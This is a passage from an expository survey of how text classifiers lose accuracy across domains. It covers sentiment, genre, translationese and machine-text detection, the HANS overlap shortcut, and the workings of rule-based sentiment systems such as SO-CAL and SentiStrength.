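Martinez and Agirre conclude that the missing collocations are enough to explain the poor transfer, and that they are missing because the corpora differ in genre and topic. When they tested the *Journal*'s collocations on each section of Brown, precision was highest on news reports, at 62.5%. Collocations from the rest of Brown had a precision of 54.1% on the same reports.

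They also found that the usual measurement overstates the loss. In their main experiment, training and test examples from the same corpus could come from the same document. When they put each file entirely in either the training set or the test set, precision within Brown fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. Rules from the *Journal* scored 44.8% on Brown, which is a drop of 12.4 points by the first measure but 6.6 by the second. The change made little difference for the *Journal*, which is more uniform.

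Blitzer, Foster and Kakade tested whether a single set of weights could serve two corpora. They trained a linear model on book and kitchen reviews together to predict star ratings from one to five. Its mean squared error on books was 1.38, compared with 1.35 for a model trained only on books, and other pairs of products gave similar results. If many important words had needed opposite weights in the two corpora, the joint model would have done much worse. λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is therefore small for these corpora, as they had assumed. This means the main problem for a classifier trained only on kitchen reviews is that it has no weights for much of the vocabulary of book reviews.

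### Is it enough to train on everything?

If missing words are the main problem and reversals are rare, an obvious remedy is to combine all available labelled corpora. *Revisiting The Old Kitchen Sink* (Mansour, Refaei and colleagues, 2013) argues that this makes special adaptation methods largely unnecessary for positive and negative sentiment. Gamon, who had reported the poor transfer in 2005, co-wrote the paper.

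They used 27 domains: 25 kinds of Amazon product, hotel reviews and tweets. For each one, they trained a logistic regression on the other 26 and compared it with a classifier trained on the target domain. The difference was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.20). These are some of the accuracies:

| Target | Trained on the target | Trained on the other 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 95.2% | 96.0% |
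| Books | 87.2% | 87.5% |
| Music | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| Magazines | 96.4% | 90.6% |
| Outdoor living | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Tweets | 72.8% | 68.5% |

The company with the hotel reviews would have had no reason to label any of them, because 26 domains together contain many more ways of praising and complaining than any one of them. Similar vocabularies don't explain this, since two domains shared only 12.48% of their features on average.

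Mansour and colleagues also looked for words that reverse polarity between domains, and found very few. "Waste" was among the 1,000 most predictive features in 20 domains and was negative in all of them. "Highly" was positive in 22 of 23 domains. The exception was tools and hardware, for which they had only 28 labelled reviews. If reversals were common, combining corpora would reduce accuracy, because the opposite weights for a word like "small" would average to almost zero.

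But I don't think this settles the question for words like "small". The examples are words that predict sentiment in 20 or more domains, so their sentiment is the least likely to depend on the product. A word that is praise for cameras and a complaint about cars could easily be missing from most of the other lists.

The accuracies also come from an easy version of the task, because Mansour and colleagues used only one-star and five-star reviews. They ran the same kind of classifier on an older benchmark that includes two-star and four-star reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. In-domain accuracy there was between 81.5% and 84.5%, six to ten points lower than on their own reviews of the same four kinds of product. The classifiers trained on other domains also had far more training texts. For the hotel test they had about 35,000, compared with at most 2,000 for the in-domain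 classifier. This advantage may hide some of the accuracy lost by changing domain.

On the older benchmark, training on three products and testing on the fourth lowered accuracy by just under three points on average. Aue and Gamon also trained on three corpora and tested on a fourth, but their result on films was much worse. The similarity of the sources can explain the difference, while their number can't, since both experiments used three. The benchmark's four corpora all hold Amazon customer reviews, labelled from the same star ratings, whereas two of Aue and Gamon's three sources for films were surveys about technical support. Twenty-five of the 27 domains in the larger experiment are also Amazon products.

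The word-sense results show even less benefit from combining corpora. Escudero and colleagues added the *Journal* examples to training sets that already contained Brown examples, and accuracy on Brown changed by less than two points for all five methods. For four of them, the *Journal* examples were not worth keeping once some Brown examples were available. Mansour and colleagues restrict their claim to positive and negative sentiment. For that task, a developer with many labelled review corpora should try combining them before anything more elaborate.

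### Getting weights from unlabelled texts

Unlabelled target texts are usually plentiful, and they can show which unfamiliar words behave like familiar ones. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) applied this idea to sentiment with a method called structural correspondence learning. The method starts from pivots, words such as "excellent" and "terrible" that are common in both corpora and mean the same in both. It uses unlabelled texts to learn which other words tend to occur with each pivot, condenses these patterns into a small number of new features, and then trains on the labelled source texts with those features added. If "a breeze" often occurs near "excellent" in kitchen reviews, it shares a feature with words of praise for books, so it gets a positive weight without appearing in any labelled text.

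Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira's method reduced the error caused by changing domain by an average of 46%, compared with a classifier without adaptation. At that rate, a ten-point loss in accuracy would shrink to 5.4 points.

The later method of Blitzer, Foster and Kakade works in a similar way. They list some of the words that got large weights without occurring in the source corpus. In the move from books to kitchen appliances, "works great", "super easy" and "evenly" became positive, while "broke", "warranty" and "mush" became negative. These weights are sensible, but "coffeemaker" also became negative, which reflects what people were complaining about more than a judgement. The gains were most consistent for pairs with little common vocabulary, such as books and kitchen appliances.

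Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, did not use pivots. They deleted words at random, often as many as 80%, from unlabelled reviews of many products and trained a neural network to restore the originals, which required it to learn which words tend to occur together. They then used the network's internal values as the features for a support vector machine trained on one product. This classifier lost the least accuracy of the methods they compared in 11 of 12 transfers between products.

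The new features also made it easier to tell which product a review was about, so the usual estimate of the divergence d between the corpora increased even though transfer improved. A classifier can transfer between corpora that look different if the features relevant to the label work the same way in both.

### What pretrained models changed

BERT and its successors are trained on a similar task, predicting hidden words, but with far more text. The encoder has therefore processed "cramped" and "thirsty" many times before it is fine-tuned on labelled camera reviews. The numbers it uses to represent "small" also depend on the neighbouring words, so "small boot" and "small camera" can move the score in opposite directions.

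Pretraining had a large effect on accuracy for product reviews. HyperAI's *Sentiment Analysis On Multi Domain Sentiment*, a leaderboard for the four-product Amazon benchmark, lists an average accuracy of 91.74% for a pretrained language model that had no labelled reviews of the target product. During fine-tuning, the model was also trained to fill in hidden words in unlabelled target reviews. Mansour and colleagues' word-count classifiers averaged 83.1%, even though they were trained on reviews of the target products themselves. Pretraining also helps on more varied sentiment corpora. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa outperformed logistic regression.

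A pretrained encoder still has to learn from the source corpus how the text relates to the label. If all the labelled examples are camera reviews, the encoder represents "small boot" differently from "small camera" but has not learned from them that "small boot" is a complaint. It may classify the phrase correctly because it resembles other complaints, or it may apply what it learned about small cameras.

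Missing vocabulary is also unlikely to explain the worst recent results, such as those of Shubeli and colleagues on hate speech and of Öhman and Koufakou on emotions. Most of the words in their test texts are ordinary English that appeared in the encoders' pretraining data. The remaining loss must come from how the classifiers learned to use those words, including any reliance on topic or genre, and from differences in the labels.

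## Cues that predict the label in one corpus only

A pretrained encoder can also lose accuracy on a new corpus because it has learned cues that accompany a label in the training corpus but are unrelated to the task. Researchers call these cues spurious correlations, or shortcuts. In *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) give the example that if many of the pages of frequently asked questions (FAQs) in a corpus happen to be about hurricanes or tax advice, a program can learn to recognise FAQs by words related to those topics.

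### How training picks up a cue

After reading a training text, a logistic regression changes the weight of each feature by this rule:

new w = old w + η(y − p)x

Here y is 1 if the text has the label and 0 if it doesn't, p is the probability the classifier gave the label, x is the value of the feature, and η is a small step size. Suppose 100 training texts each contain "hurricane" once, and 90 of them are FAQs. At the start all weights are zero and p is 0.5, so each FAQ adds 0.5η to the weight of "hurricane" and each of the other 10 texts subtracts 0.5η. If the program adds up the changes before applying them, the weight rises by 40η. This increase doesn't depend on whether hurricanes have anything to do with the format of a FAQ. Fine-tuning an encoder works on the same principle, with far more weights.

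A test on held-out texts from the same corpus can't reveal that a classifier relies on cues specific to that corpus, such as actors' names in film reviews or the topics of FAQs. One classifier might recognise FAQs by their form and be right 90% of the time in any corpus, while another goes by topic and is right 95% of the time in the training corpus but 50% elsewhere. The second would score higher on the in-domain test, and a larger test set from the same source would only measure its lead more precisely.

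### Genre and topic

Roussinov and Sharoff measured the effect of topic on genre classification. They collected 1.7 million English texts in six genres, each from its own source, such as reviews from Amazon, instructions from StackExchange and encyclopedic articles from Wikipedia. They also built a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and scores each text on each group. The model had 25 topics, such as entertainment, health and law.

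For each topic they made two training sets with equal numbers of texts from every genre. The on-topic set held the texts that scored highest on the topic, and the off-topic set those that scored lowest. They fine-tuned encoders on each set and tested both on the same separate on-topic texts. The size of the training set, the label frequencies and the sources of the labels were all the same, so the difference is a target drop caused by topic. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the topics:

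| Encoder | Training texts per genre | Trained on-topic | Trained off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 30 | 79.5% | 49.9% |
| BERT | 1,000 | 85.1% | 68.8% |
| RoBERTa | 30 | 77.0% | 52.1% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 | 94.9% | 78.8% |

With 1,000 texts per genre, both encoders lost about 16 points. The paper's text gives a slightly larger average loss, from 86.4% to 66.8%. People correctly identified the genre of 93% of a sample of texts.

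The loss could be larger still in a completely new corpus. Each genre came from one source, so an encoder could do well by recognising Amazon instead of reviews, or StackExchange instead of instructions, and both training sets contained these cues. Roussinov and Sharoff removed numbers and punctuation to make the sources less recognisable, but the sources also differ in wording.

To weaken the link between topic and genre, they trained a text generator for each genre on the off-topic texts, gave it keywords from the missing topic, and added its output to the training set. F1 rose by two to six points on average, and from 57.6% to 73.0% in one of the best cases. Adding texts generated without the topic keywords made no noticeable difference, so the gain didn't come simply from having more training texts.

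Examples in a prompt can mislead a language model in a similar way. In spring 2023 Roussinov and Sharoff gave ChatGPT five examples of each of two genres and asked it to classify a further text. It was right 83% of the time with on-topic examples and 42% with off-topic ones. With only 72 test cases, 42% is hard to distinguish from guessing. They had also asked ChatGPT how the two genres differed, and one difference it listed was that texts in the first genre were about musicians and their careers.

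### Translated and original English

Translated English differs slightly from text originally written in English, for instance in how often it uses certain common words. In *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese*, Rabinovich and Wintner (2016) trained support vector machines to tell the two apart in three corpora: the proceedings of the European Parliament (Europarl) and the Canadian parliament (Hansard), and literary classics. All the translations were from French. The classifiers labeled chunks of about 2,000 words using the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "whereas". Half the chunks were translations, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

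| Trained on | Tested on Europarl | Tested on Hansard | Tested on literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europarl | 94.7% | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| Hansard | 59.7% | 98.1% | 58.7% |
| Literature | 64.3% | 61.5% | 97.3% |

The in-domain scores on the diagonal come from cross-validation over chunks, which can put parts of one novel in both the training and the test set. These scores may be somewhat too high, as Martinez and Agirre's first scores for word senses were, but the overlap is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 to 40 points. Training on two corpora and testing on the third gave no more than 64.1%.

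Two explanations from earlier sections, unseen words and labels that change meaning between corpora, don't apply here. Function words occur in every corpus, so the classifiers had weights for nearly all of them. The labels also mean the same thing everywhere, since a text's original language is a matter of fact. For *A Parallel Corpus of Translationese* (2015), Rabinovich, Wintner and Lewinsohn checked the original language of Europarl sentences by comparing what was recorded in five versions of the proceedings, and they discarded the 0.5% of sentence pairs on which the versions disagreed.

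The signs of translation differ between corpora. The phrase "ladies and gentlemen" appears 1,258 times in the translated Europarl chunks and 12 times in the original ones, so it is an excellent cue for translation in that parliament's speeches but a poor one in novels. Original English also varies. Some "original" Europarl English is by non-native speakers, because many members of the European Parliament choose to speak English rather than their first language.

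Rabinovich and Wintner's solution was to find the two groups afresh in each corpus, without labels. They used k-means clustering, which works as follows:

1. Represent each chunk by its function-word frequencies and pick two starting points, called centroids.
2. Assign each chunk to the nearer centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average position of its chunks, and repeat from step 2 until the groups stop changing.

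Since the result depends on the starting points, they ran the procedure five times and kept the run whose chunks were closest to their centroids. The clusters matched the true division for 88.6% of chunks in Europarl, 88.9% in Hansard, 78.8% in literature and 87.5% in a small corpus of TED talks. These accuracies are roughly 8 to 19 points below those of in-domain classifiers with the same kind of features, but far above those of any classifier trained on another corpus.

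Clustering alone doesn't show which group is the translations. To name the clusters, Rabinovich and Wintner took labelled samples from Europarl and Hansard and listed the function words that were more than 5% more frequent in originals, and those more than 5% less frequent. From these lists they made a typical profile of original text, O, and one of translated text, T. They then measured the distance D between each profile and the word frequencies in each cluster. Cluster 1 gets the name "original" if

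D(O, C₁) × D(T, C₂) < D(O, C₂) × D(T, C₁)

and "translated" otherwise. The names were correct in every experiment, including those on literature and TED talks, which had contributed nothing to the lists.

The method is therefore not entirely free of labels, and its list of marker words is a small lexicon drawn from two corpora. Yet the lexicon still works on corpora where the trained classifiers fail. A likely reason is that it is used to make only one decision per corpus, based on the average of many chunks, while a classifier has to label every chunk separately. A weak tendency that holds across corpora is enough to make a decision from an average, but not to label individual chunks.

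Clustering has a weakness too, because it divides texts by whatever difference between them is largest. When Rabinovich and Wintner mixed Europarl and Hansard, the two clusters matched the two parliaments with 93.7% accuracy, but matched whether a text was translated with only 50.3%. Splitting the mixture by corpus first and then dividing each part in two raised the accuracy for translation to 91.3%. With literature added as a third corpus, that accuracy was only 67.5%. The method suits a fairly uniform corpus where there is good reason to believe that translation is the main division.

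### Machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text often use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity than human writing because language models favour likely words.

*AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT* (Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues, 2023) compared perplexity classifiers with a fine-tuned RoBERTa on a harder version of the task. Each ten-sentence text began with human writing and usually switched to ChatGPT's partway through, and the classifier had to find the switch. The texts were presidential speeches, recipes, newspaper articles and short stories. Kushnareva and colleagues trained the classifiers on three of these kinds and tested them on the fourth. The perplexity classifiers used only a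 few numbers per sentence, which the researchers calculated with a small language model without training it further.

RoBERTa lost about half its accuracy on the unseen kind of text, while the best perplexity classifiers lost about 15% of theirs. When speeches were left out of training, RoBERTa correctly classified 67.6% of held-out texts of the other three kinds but only 36.3% of speeches. A perplexity classifier scored 52.5% and 52.0%, respectively. These source drops compare accuracy on different kinds of text, so they also depend on how hard each kind is. The perplexity classifier did better on short stories than on the kinds it had trained on, presumably because the stories were easier for it.

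The perplexity classifier fell from 60.4% to 24.1% on recipes, and RoBERTa tended to label them as machine-written almost from the start. Kushnareva and colleagues attribute this to numbered lists, which are common in both recipes and ChatGPT's answers. Another cue, sentence length, gave an accuracy of 20% to 32% on its own within the training domains, but on unseen domains it did worse than always choosing the most common answer.

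More recent work shows how much a classifier's performance depends on its training texts. In *TSM-BENCH*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) collected two kinds of machine-written Wikipedia text. Generic text came from simple requests to write an article about a subject. Task-specific text came from jobs that editors give to language models, such as summarising an article or drafting a paragraph from supplied sources. They fine-tuned mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on each kind.

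In-domain scores on generic text were between 92.8% and 100%, but no English encoder trained on generic text (Wikipedia, news or reviews) scored above 73.3% on the task-specific texts. mDeBERTa averaged about 90% on summaries when trained on summaries, so those texts were not too difficult for it. There was little loss in the other direction. The encoder trained on English task-specific text averaged 89.7% over all the test sets, including generic news and reviews.

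Quaremba and colleagues then estimated how much each piece of a text contributed to the encoder's decisions. After generic training, the encoder depended heavily on formatting such as "==", which marks a section heading on Wikipedia. It gave more weight to meaningful words after task-specific training. The training rule may explain why the generically trained encoder learned little else. Once formatting alone brings p close to y, the term (y − p) is nearly zero and the other weights hardly change. Task-specific texts have fewer such easy cues, so the encoder has to learn others, which also happen to work on generic text.

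However, training on one task does not reliably transfer to others. An encoder trained on English summaries averaged 72.1% on the other editing tasks, and one trained on opening paragraphs averaged 60.5%. The remaining two encoders scored close to chance.

Detectors not fitted to these texts did no better. Four detectors, including Binoculars, which is based on perplexity, scored above 93% on generic Wikipedia text but only between 47% and 73% on the editing tasks. Perplexity was more robust than fine-tuning when the subject changed in 2023, but it helps less when machine-written text becomes more like human writing.

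### Fewer features and a smaller loss

In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) tested whether features chosen by people transfer better than those an encoder learns. They trained a linear support vector machine on 284 measurements, including sentence counts, parts of speech and emotional vocabulary, and compared it with a fine-tuned Longformer, an encoder for long texts. The training texts came from 30 language models and ten kinds of writing. The new test set had four other kinds of writing, with machine texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol.

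| Detector | In-domain macro-F1 | Macro-F1 on new texts | In-domain AUC | AUC on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 90.7% | 70.3% | 0.985 | 0.892 |
| 284 features | 83.2% | 81.1% | 0.969 | 0.883 |

The Longformer encoder lost 20 points of macro-F1, while the hand-chosen features lost two. The two lost almost the same amount of AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and Longformer stayed slightly ahead. Most of Longformer's extra loss in macro-F1 therefore came from a badly placed threshold. It still ranked the new texts well, and adjusting the threshold with a few labelled examples could probably have recovered much of the difference.

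Three of the 284 features measure lexical richness, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. With these three alone, macro-F1 was 78.0% in-domain and 89.4% on the new texts. Adding the other 281 features raised the in-domain score by five points and lowered the score on new texts by eight, as one would expect if many of them were cues specific to the training corpora. The new texts must also have been easier in some respects, because the three features scored higher on them than in-domain.

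Hand-chosen features did not always transfer. When El Attar and colleagues held out one kind of writing and one family of language models at a time, macro-F1 averaged only 60.2%, ranging from 43.3% for encyclopedic passages to 81.1% for scientific writing.

### Word overlap in sentence pairs

In these studies, researchers usually noticed the cue afterwards. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) instead began with a suspected cue and built a test in which relying on it gives the wrong answer. The task was natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by interpreting the passive correctly, or by answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first.

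In MNLI, a standard training corpus for natural language inference, McCoy and colleagues found 2,419 pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The label is "yes" (the first sentence implies the second) for 2,158 of these pairs, so a program can label 89% of them correctly from word overlap alone. The other 261 are weak evidence against the overlap rule, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, and a program can handle those with another shortcut.

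The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In half of them, the first sentence implies the second, as their shared words suggest. In the other half it doesn't, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". Four systems trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on the first half. On the second half, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT had 84% accuracy on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object. Language experts got 97% of a sample of HANS right, and untrained online workers got 76%, with similar accuracy on both halves.

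To test whether the training corpus was the cause, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT then did very well on HANS, but its accuracy on MNLI rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the two versions would have looked equally good on MNLI alone. But when the added pairs left out passives for which the answer was "yes", BERT got none of those right, probably because all the passives it saw had the answer "no".

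McCoy and colleagues remark that hand-coded rules might handle HANS well, but they didn't test any. Rules for subjects, objects and passives would not learn to rely on word overlap from training data, although the people writing them could still miss some constructions.

### Repeating the training

If several cues fit the training corpus equally well, chance can determine which one a classifier learns. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

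| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |
| HANS, first sentence contains a phrase such as "behind the manager" and the second rearranges the nouns | 4% | 76% |

On MNLI, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues suggest that runs differ because training can end in many different sets of weights with about the same error on the training corpus, and small accidents determine which set it reaches. Starting from a different pretrained model adds more variation. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites experiments in which changing the pretraining seed also changed individual predictions, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text.

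A rule-based system gives the same labels each time, but an encoder's cross-corpus score from a single fine-tuning run may be unusually good or bad. Choosing the run with the best in-domain score wouldn't help when all 100 runs score within 1.2 points of each other in-domain. HANS is an extreme case because it was designed to target one cue, so scores on ordinary corpora will probably vary less between runs. Even so, a small difference between an encoder and a set of rules means little unless the researchers trained the encoder more than once.

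### What pretraining repaired

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that pretrained encoders such as BERT lost substantially less accuracy than word-count classifiers and older neural networks across seven datasets with realistic changes in the test texts. The encoders were also better at recognising texts unlike the training texts, a task on which many of the older models did worse than chance. Larger encoders were not always more robust, but pretraining on more varied texts helped.

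The advantage of pretrained models doesn't extend to every kind of change. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models on noisy data and found the pretrained ones less robust than the traditional ones.

BOSS, a later and harder benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, covers five language tasks, including sentiment and toxicity. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), each task has one large training corpus and three test corpora from other sources. The sentiment training texts are Amazon reviews. The toxicity tests, which *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) also uses, include implied hate speech and comments altered to deceive classifiers. A low score on BOSS can therefore reflect difficult texts as well as a change of domain.

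*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that on BOSS, models with higher in-domain scores also tended to do better on the other corpora. This is compatible with the results for the 100 BERTs, because better models usually do better on every corpus when the models differ widely in quality, but small differences in in-domain scores barely help predict which models will stay accurate when a cue is missing.

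For their 2026 results on machine-written text, El Attar and colleagues trained Longformer and FastText, a simple word-based classifier, on the same texts. Comparing the two gives a newer check of what Hendrycks and colleagues found. FastText's macro-F1 fell from 74.1% to 60.5% on the new texts, a smaller drop than Longformer's 20 points. But its AUC fell by 0.142, compared with 0.093 for Longformer, and it scored lower than Longformer on every test. Longformer, the pretrained encoder, still ranked unfamiliar texts better and lost less of that ability, even though more of its labels changed from right to wrong.

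## How a rule-based sentiment system reaches a decision

Anyone who has a rule-based system's lexicon and instructions can follow its decisions step by step. The simplest sentiment system adds up the lexicon's scores for the words in a text and labels the text "positive" if the total is above zero.

Simply adding up word scores goes wrong even on short sentences. The lexicon of SO-CAL, Taboada and colleagues' system, scores "spectacular" at +5 and "inspire" at +2. With plain addition, "It's not a spectacular film" gets +5, and "This movie was inspired by true events" gets +2 although it expresses no opinion. Addition also gives "somewhat sleazy" the same score as "sleazy", and it counts "great" as praise in "This should have been a great movie". Over a whole review, the total leans towards positive, because people prefer positive words even when they complain. Taboada and colleagues found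 almost twice as many positive as negative words in their texts.

### Turney's scores from web searches

People can assign word scores by hand, or a program can calculate them by counting. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002), Turney used web pages to calculate scores for two-word phrases instead of single words, because "unpredictable steering" is a complaint about a car but "unpredictable plot" may be praise for a film. His system uses a part-of-speech tagger to pick out pairs that include an adjective or adverb, and it skips proper names so that the product's name can't affect the result.

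The method then compares how strongly each phrase is associated with "excellent" and with "poor". Turney chose these words because review sites commonly use them to describe five stars and one star. His measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a and b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

PMI is zero if a and b occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often. The score of a phrase, its semantic orientation (SO), is a difference between two such values:

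SO(phrase) = PMI(phrase, "excellent") − PMI(phrase, "poor")

The probability of the phrase itself appears in both terms and cancels out, which leaves only numbers that a search engine can supply:

SO(phrase) = log₂ [ hits(phrase NEAR "excellent") · hits("poor") / ( hits(phrase NEAR "poor") · hits("excellent") ) ]

Here "hits" is the number of pages found, and NEAR means within ten words. Suppose a phrase occurs near "excellent" on 60 pages and near "poor" on 30, while "excellent" is on 4 million pages in all and "poor" on 8 million. The score is log₂(60 × 8 / (30 × 4)) = 2. The phrase gets one point because it occurs near "excellent" on twice as many pages as near "poor", and another because "excellent" is half as common as "poor" overall.

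Turney's program averages the scores of all the phrases in a review and labels the review "recommended" if the average is positive. It found 17 phrases in one unfavourable review of a bank, with scores ranging from +5.8 for "direct deposits" to −8.5 for "unethical practices". These scores use natural logarithms, which rescales them all equally. The average was −1.2, so the program correctly labelled the review "not recommended".

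Two phrases, "unethical practices" and "low funds", accounted for about three quarters of that review's negative total. Scores this extreme probably come from phrases that never occurred near "excellent". Turney added 0.01 to each count to avoid dividing by zero, so finding one page instead of none changes a score by ln(1.01 / 0.01), or 4.6. The scores of rare phrases are therefore unreliable. Reviews had 26 phrases on average, and averaging the scores within each review reduces the effect.

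The method did worst on film reviews. A five-star review of *The Matrix* praised an actor for making his character seem "even more evil", and "more evil" scored −4.4. The score is reasonable for the phrase, but an evil character doesn't make a film bad. Adding a constant to the scores of all film reviews didn't raise accuracy. Turney attributes this to negative reviews mentioning pleasant things, just as positive ones mention unpleasant things. Banks and cars, by contrast, are usually good overall if their parts are good.

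Gamon and Aue (2005), in *Automatic identification of sentiment vocabulary*, calculated similar scores from 406,818 unlabelled car reviews instead of the web. They replaced "excellent" and "poor" with ten words, such as "love" and "unreliable", that they had often seen in the reviews. This fits the scores to cars, but not always to the type of car under review. The 100 top-scoring words included "roomy" and "space" but also "small" and "smaller", presumably because some buyers want a large car and others a small one. A program using this list would wrongly count "small boot" as praise in a review of a large family car. The top 100 also included "leather" and "husband", so the method picks up some words that merely accompany praise.

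### SentiStrength's short-window rules

SentiStrength scores positive and negative sentiment in short, informal messages. Its second version, described in *Sentiment Strength Detection for the Social Web* (Thelwall, Buckley and Paltoglou, 2012), gives each text a positive score from 1 to 5 and a separate negative score, because a short message can express both.

SentiStrength uses the scores of the strongest positive word and the strongest negative word instead of adding up all the word scores. *Heart and Soul*, Thelwall's chapter on how the program works, gives the example "Mike is horrible and nasty but I am lovely. I am fantastic." The sentiment words score −4, −3, 2 and 3, so the result is 3 for positive and −4 for negative. Adding the four scores would give −2 and hide that both feelings are strong.

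Most of the remaining rules look only at adjacent words or at spelling:

- A booster word changes the strength of the sentiment word after it by one point, upwards for "very" and downwards for "somewhat".
- A negating word makes the sentiment word after it neutral, even if there is a booster in between. "I do not hate him" is therefore not negative, but not positive either.
- When two strong negative words occur in a row, the second gains a point, so "nasty hateful" scores −5.
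- A list of idioms overrides the scores of single words. "Shock horror" scores −2, although "shock" alone scores −3 and "horror" −4.
- Extra letters, as in "haaaappy", and repeated exclamation marks add a point.

The program does no grammatical analysis, because social media posts often ignore standard grammar. It uses the idiom list to handle ambiguous words. For example, "like" is neutral by default, as in "I look like an idiot", but the list gives phrases such as "I like" a positive score.

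None of these rules can detect irony. In Thelwall's example, a comment that "warmongers will be happy that another 10 soldiers were killed today", the system counts "happy" as positive. He tried several rules for sarcasm, including one that looked for a politician's name together with a winking emoticon, but all were wrong more often than right.

### Intensifiers, negation and unreal statements in SO-CAL

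SO-CAL is designed for longer texts. Its rules adjust word scores before adding them. An intensifier changes a word's score by a percentage. "Slightly" takes off 50%, "somewhat" takes off 30%, "really" adds 15% and "very" adds 25%. "Sleazy" scores −3, so "somewhat sleazy" scores −3 × 0.70 = −2.1. Intensifiers can also stack. "Good" scores 3, so "really very good" scores 3 × 1.25 × 1.15 ≈ 4.3.

The obvious way to handle "not" is to reverse the sign. But this makes "not excellent" (−5) worse than "not good" (−3), and "not very good" (−3.75) also worse than "not good". SO-CAL instead moves the score four points towards the opposite side:

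| Phrase | Sign reversed | Moved by four points |
|---|---|---|
| not excellent | −5 | 5 − 4 = +1 |
| not good | −3 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| not very good | −3.75 | 3.75 − 4 = −0.25 |
| not terrible | +5 | −5 + 4 = −1 |

SO-CAL looks for a negating word by searching backwards from the sentiment word, skipping only certain kinds of word. When it starts from an adjective, it can skip "a", "the" and forms of "be", but not a pronoun. In "I don't think it is worth mentioning", the search from "worth" therefore stops at "it" and misses "don't". Taboada and colleagues also wrote a version that searches back to the start of the clause, which would find "don't", but the more restricted version worked better overall.

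Linguists use the term irrealis for sentences that describe things that did not happen or may not be true. To handle these, SO-CAL ignores all sentiment words in questions, in quotation marks, and in any clause that contains a marker such as "should", "if", "any" or "expect". Another rule overrides this one when a word such as "this" shows that the thing described exists, so SO-CAL still counts the insult in a rhetorical question about how an author gets away with selling "this amateurish crap".

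SO-CAL corrects the positive lean by making every negative score 50% stronger. It also reduces the weight of repeated words, counting the second occurrence at one half of its score, the third at one third, and so on, so four uses of "excellent" add 10.4 points instead of 20.

### Rules that follow a parse tree

Searching nearby words is only a rough way to find what "not" or "very" applies to. "Huge" strengthens the negative word "problems" in "I have huge problems", but expresses its own judgement in "The house is huge". In "I do not plan to make you suffer", four words separate "not" from "suffer", so a search limited to the closest words could miss the negation.

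The system in *Universal, Unsupervised (Rule-Based), Uncovered Sentiment Analysis* (Vilares, Gómez-Rodríguez and Alonso, 2016) uses grammar to determine what each word affects. A parser first turns the sentence into a tree by attaching every word except the main one to another word, its head, and naming the relation between them. In "huge problems", it attaches "huge" to "problems" as a modifier, so "huge" acts as an intensifier. In "The house is huge", it attaches "huge" to "is" as a complement, so "huge" keeps its own sentiment score.

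Each rule is an operation with five parts:

- **Transformation:** the change to a score.
- **Trigger:** the words, parts of speech and grammatical relations that set off the operation.
- **Levels:** how far the operation climbs up the tree from its trigger.
- **Priority:** a number that decides which operation goes first when several reach the same word.
- **Scope:** which score the operation changes once it has climbed, either that of the word it has reached or that of a branch below it.

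There are two transformations. For a score σ, they are

shift: σ − α if σ > 0, and σ + α if σ < 0

weighting: σ × (1 + β)

Negation uses the shift, with SO-CAL's α of 4. Intensifiers use the weighting, and β is the percentage from SO-CAL's lexicon, such as 0.25 for "very". These are the main operations:

| Trigger | Transformation | Levels | Priority | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensifier | Weighting, β from the lexicon | 1 | 3 | The word reached, or its adjective complement |
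| Negating word | Shift | 1 | 2 | The word reached, its complement, or the nearest branch to the right with a score |
| "But" | Weighting, β = −0.25 | 1 | 1 | The nearest branch to the left with a score |
| "If" | Weighting that cancels the score | 2 | 3 | The word reached, or the nearest branch to the right with a score |

When the table lists several scopes, the program uses the first that fits. In "I do not plan to make you suffer", the program moves up from "not" to "plan", which has no score, so it applies the shift to the branch that contains "suffer", however many words separate "suffer" from "not".

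Every word starts with its score from the lexicon, or zero if the lexicon doesn't list it. The program then visits the words from the bottom of the tree upwards, so that it reaches each word only after all those below it. At each word it does the following:

1. Collect any operations that the word triggers.
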